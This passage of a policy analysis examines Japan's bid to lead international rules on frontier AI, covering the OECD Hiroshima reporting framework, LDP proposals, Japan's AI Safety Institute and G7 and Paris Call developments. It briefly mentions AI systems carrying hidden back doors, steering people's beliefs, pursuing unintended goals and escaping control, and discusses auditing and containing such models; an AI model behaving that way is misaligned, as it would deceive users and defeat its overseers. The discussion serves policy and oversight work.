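One remedy would be to score the reports. Participants strongly objected to this when the OECD and University of Tokyo researchers consulted them, arguing that a ranking would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. They have a point while reporting is voluntary, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that stays silent or never reports. But the objection also protects companies with something to hide, and Bogen and colleagues suspected that some would resist closer comparison for that reason. They proposed the milder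 step of having organizations state which parts of their reports independent auditors had checked and what the auditors found.

### The 2026 revision

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting form in Paris, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. Many of the open questions now have checkboxes, and each question is marked for model developers, application developers or deployers, so a small company can skip those that don't apply to it. The OECD (2026) reported more than 50 pledges to use the new form, including from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Google and Anthropic, which had committed in 2025, were not on the list at the launch, though organizations can submit reports at any time. The OECD's next analysis will include reports received by 1 September 2026.

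Tick-boxes make answers easier to compare, but a tick beside "internal red teaming" gives little information. The OECD partly addressed this with written follow-up questions. Its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* requires organizations to explain who decides whether to release a system and what evidence they need. Organizations must also describe how they decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable", a term the Code leaves undefined. New questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, include whether people can interrupt them and whether the organization logs their actions. The form has space throughout to name the tools and metrics used, but none specifically for the results.

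Version 2.0 still does not require organizations to list the risks they face or state which safeguard addresses which risk. In the main question on managing risk, organizations describe their practices at each stage of a system's life, from design to operation, so a company could fill in every row without naming any risks.

Saeri and colleagues studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including the 100 largest. Of the 100 largest, 71 described some safeguard against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Without that link, an outsider cannot judge whether the safeguard is adequate. 32 of the 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

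The study covers annual reports, websites and policy documents rather than the OECD questionnaires, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample. It therefore does not test the framework. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledged that version 2.0 mentions specific risk areas and invites organizations to describe when their systems could pose intolerable risks. But organizations can easily decline, and a company worried about secrecy can name a risk without revealing how its defences work.

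They compared AI reporting with the early years of climate reporting, which was also voluntary and inconsistent. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The G7 has not made reporting compulsory for AI developers.

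## The team's case for Japan leading the rules on frontier AI

In its 2023 white paper, the project team asked only that Japan take an active part in international rule-making, but a year later it wanted Japan to lead. By 2026 the team's successor, the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee, wanted Japan to lead international talks on how to audit and contain the most powerful models, often called frontier AI. Japan's ability to examine such models grew much more slowly than the party's ambitions.

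### An institute, guidelines and a call for legislation

On 14 December 2023, eight days after the G7 leaders endorsed the results of the Hiroshima process, the party wrote in its emergency proposal on AI safety that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. Britain had hosted an AI safety summit in November, and Britain and the United States had announced institutes to study the subject. The party wanted the government to write guidelines for Japanese businesses based on the G7 texts and to work towards legislation requiring businesses to follow them. It also wanted a safety institute with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI.

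The government opened Japan's AISI in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. In the 2024 white paper, the LDP attributed the institute to its own proposal. The Cabinet Office, in slides from early 2026 titled *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, instead traces it to the British summit and an instruction Kishida gave at the AI Strategy Council in December 2023. Both accounts may be right, but the party had pointed to the British and American institutes, so the idea was not originally its own.

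In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which apply the G7 texts in Japan. The guidelines are voluntary.

### The draft basic law

Legislation took longer. On 16 February 2024, five volunteers from the team's working group (four lawyers and the law professor Naoto Ikugai) presented the outline of a Basic Act on Promoting Responsible AI. The LDP reprinted the outline in an annex to the 2024 white paper.

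Under the outline, the state would designate certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers" based on the scale and purpose of their models. The outline did not settle the criteria, but it suggested the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, as one possible measure of scale. It also left open whether companies would have to come forward or the state would have to find them, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

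A designated developer would have seven duties. These follow the White House commitments of July 2023 almost item by item, and each has a rough counterpart in the Code of Conduct.

| Duty in the draft law | Closest action in the Code | How the Code differs |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders test AI for especially high-risk fields | 1 | Covers all advanced AI systems and names seven dangers to consider |
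| Share information about risks with other companies and the government | 4 | Also includes researchers |
| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights | 6 | Adds a programme against insider threats |
| Have third parties find and report weaknesses | 2 | Encourages rewards for people who report them |
| Tell users when generative AI is in use | 7 | Asks for marks on the content itself, where feasible |
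| Publish what the AI can and cannot do | 3 | Asks for a report on every significant release, with test results |
| Promote research on risks to society | 8 | Much the same |

The Code is often more detailed than the draft law's duties, and it covers subjects they omit, such as data quality and copyright. The draft law would have gone further on enforcement than the Code, which relies on voluntary, unverified reports. Developers would have had to report regularly on their compliance to the state or to a third party such as Japan's AISI. The state would have reviewed the reports, published its assessment and, in some cases, told a developer to correct its failings. After a breach or an incident, it could have demanded further reports and inspected the developer's premises. Penalties would have included fines and criminal punishment.

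Companies would still have had a large say, because they or their industry bodies were to write the standards that spelled out the duties. The most important question the drafters left open was probably how the law would apply outside Japan. Most leading developers were abroad, where Japanese officials cannot inspect at will, so the law would have relied on fines and on companies' wish to do business in Japan.

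In April the team asked the government to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework, based on the draft, for models with extremely high risks. It wanted voluntary guidelines to remain the basis for everything else. It also wanted Japan to continue leading international rule-making, building on the Hiroshima AI Process, and to set up a high-level network between Japan's AISI and similar institutes abroad.

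The team had also widened its view of the dangers since 2023. In March it had heard Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, speak on government policy. In the white paper it noted experts' fears that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act requires the government to issue guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and allows it to investigate problems and advise companies. It leaves out provisions for designating developers, giving them specific duties, requiring regular reports and imposing penalties.

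### Testing before release, audits and containment

On 19 December 2025 the subcommittee made another emergency proposal, this time about Japan's AISI. It wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first rely on other public agencies and private organizations, and later do the work itself. The subcommittee asked for the institute's staff to grow from 30 to 60, with Britain's institute as the benchmark, and for salaries above the civil-service scale. It also wanted every ministry to lend the institute people.

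Takaichi went further the same day and told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. According to the Cabinet Office, the government planned to use 8.8 billion yen from that year's supplementary budget to strengthen the institute, which had received 380 million yen from the previous supplementary budget.

In the same slides, the Cabinet Office acknowledged the institute's weaknesses. With little money and few staff, the institute had mainly written guides for companies. It could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and NEC and others had built, under contract, a tool that it published under its own name. It did not check models for hidden back doors or for attempts to steer people's beliefs. In October 2025 it had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on evaluation methods, tools and research trends, but the Cabinet Office does not list testing before release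 among the agreement's main items.

The subcommittee set out its wider programme in the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* in May 2026. By then it had heard Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, speak about AGI, and Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from general release because it could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. The subcommittee asked the communications ministry to lead international discussions on auditing especially powerful models that could threaten society, and on containing them if they did. It presented these talks as the next stage of the Hiroshima AI Process.

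The request takes up one sentence in a paper of about forty pages. The subcommittee did not specify which models would count, who would audit them, whether a developer could refuse, or how containment would work. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can recall all the copies, and governments would need a different plan.

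The subcommittee also wanted the government to have stronger powers at home. Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, the government can investigate and ask companies for information. The subcommittee wanted it to consider penalties for companies that refuse in bad faith, and warned that Japan must not have less information than the United States, Europe or China in an emergency. It also revived the draft basic law's idea of reports on safety arrangements, but only asked the government to keep considering it. Ikugai, Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura, three of the five people who wrote that draft, belonged to the working group for the new paper.

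Its other international request was for Japan to host the AI summit in fiscal 2028. The summit series began in Britain in 2023, and Switzerland has announced that it will host in 2027. On the usual rotation, Japan will not chair the G7 again until 2030, so a summit would give it a host's influence over the agenda sooner.

### The case for Japan

The subcommittee relied mainly on Japan's record, which it traced from the 2016 G7 talks to the Hiroshima AI Process. The record shows that Japanese officials can get governments with very different laws to agree on a text. But the texts were non-binding and required little of the governments. An agreement to let outsiders examine a company's most valuable product would be much harder to reach.

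A better argument is that Japan sits between the American and European approaches. The Cabinet Office describes the United States as opposed to regulation and keen on exports, the EU as relying on law, and Japan as encouraging voluntary action. A government in the middle can suggest terms that neither side would accept from the other, and in 2023 the G7 agreed on a code that each member could apply in its own way. This position is awkward on audits, because Japan has no law requiring developers to submit to them and would be asking other governments to discuss powers it has not given itself.

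Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 to gather support for the Process beyond the G7. Officials from about 40 countries and regions came to its first in-person meeting in Tokyo in February 2025, according to the communications ministry. Membership had reached 59 by November 2025, the ministry told a panel on AI governance, and Takaichi put it at 60 the following February. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. A parallel group for companies and other organizations grew from 16 members at its launch to 52 in October 2026.

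These numbers show that Japan is good at bringing governments together. They are weaker evidence that it could lead on frontier AI, because joining requires little more than support for the spirit of the Process. The group's plan for 2026, which the ministry summarizes in *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, consists of voluntary workshops, seminars, training courses and shared websites. In one project, the ministry, Singapore's media development authority and Fayston Preparatory School compare the reporting framework with national rules. The planned activities are useful, especially for countries with few AI specialists, but the summary doesn't mention testing or auditing frontier models.

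### The case against

Japan has few companies at the frontier, so the audits it discusses will be of other countries' products until an effort to build top models at home succeeds. The subcommittee acknowledged a large gap with the leading countries in investment, adoption by companies and skilled people. It wants a publicly funded project, with 387 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget, to match the world's top models as a basis for AI agents by 2027.

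Japan depends on foreign models, so it has good reason to want audits, and its government may be a fairer host because it has no leading developer to protect. But Japan has little bargaining power, and it would be an applicant under the kind of scheme that leaders discussed at the G7's Evian summit in June 2026. That scheme would give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

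Japan's strongest bargaining position may be in chips. Japanese companies hold 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 53% of the market for the main semiconductor materials, according to the LDP. The subcommittee wanted to use these strengths to make Japan indispensable to the AI industry, but it did not connect them with audits or containment.

Britain and the United States are also well ahead in testing. In the Cabinet Office's comparison, Britain's institute had more than 200 staff in 2025, about 90 of them specialists, and privileged access to the leading models. Japan's had 31 people, some of whom also had other jobs. Japan's institute leads work on joint testing in an international network of institutes, but that role involves coordination rather than early access to models.

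The extra staff the party proposes would let Japan do better tests, but developers would still need a reason to hand over their models. The US institute had only about 30 people in 2024, roughly as many as Japan's, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Those companies are American and have obvious reasons to cooperate with their own government.

Japan's attendance at the AI summits does not help its case either. It sent parliamentary vice-ministers to the first three, and was the only G7 member that sent nobody of ministerial rank to any of them in person. Kishida joined the British summit online and sent a video to the Seoul summit. Takaichi sent a video to the fourth, in India.

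The change in American policy in 2025 is harder to judge. In February, the United States and Britain refused to support the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which more than 60 governments, including Japan's, endorsed. In June, the US renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its work towards competitiveness and national security. In December, G7 ministers meeting in Montreal opened the AI part of their declaration (G7, 2025) with growth, productivity and wider adoption.

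This left room for another government to keep frontier risks on the agenda, and Japan could reasonably claim that role. It also meant that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had less interest in joint safety rules. Since the G7 works by consensus, even a skilled chair could not have achieved much without US support.

### How far the G7 has moved

In a declaration on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers acknowledged that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. They praised the revised reporting framework and favoured a response that promotes innovation. They also agreed to start discussions on making different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to the communications ministry's summary.

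Takaichi raised the "serious risks posed by frontier AI" with the other leaders at Evian on 17 June, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). She also told them that Japan hoped to host an AI summit. Japan's foreign ministry (2026) notes that President Macron had already backed the idea in April.

The digital ministers went further when they met online on 20 October. The fullest account, by 春夏冬, draws on the communications ministry's release and its provisional translation of the French chair's statement. The ministers discussed cyber risks, misuse, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. They considered what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and the chair concluded that G7 members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and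 incidents. One option was a high-level group to connect the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but the ministers did not decide to set it up.

This is close to the subcommittee's concerns but falls well short of its request. The chair wanted to build on existing bodies, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, through voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered help with risk assessment and information sharing, and proposed using the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. In this account, neither he nor the chair mentioned compulsory audits or a plan for containing a dangerous model.

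Other G7 members were also trying to lead. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an AI safety organization, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 9 November France hosted a meeting on AI security, which Takaichi joined online. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that she called international cooperation essential, named cyberattacks and loss of control among the new dangers, and repeated that Japan wanted to host a summit soon.

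The meeting produced the Paris Call, whose signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, and it names the Hiroshima AI Process first among the earlier efforts it builds on.

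Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Tokyo company Sakana AI signed, but the Japanese government is not on the list. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reports that Takaichi did not sign. The text, which France produced, covers independent evaluation, the subject closest to the audits that the subcommittee wanted Japan to champion. Japan could still join, because the declaration remains open.
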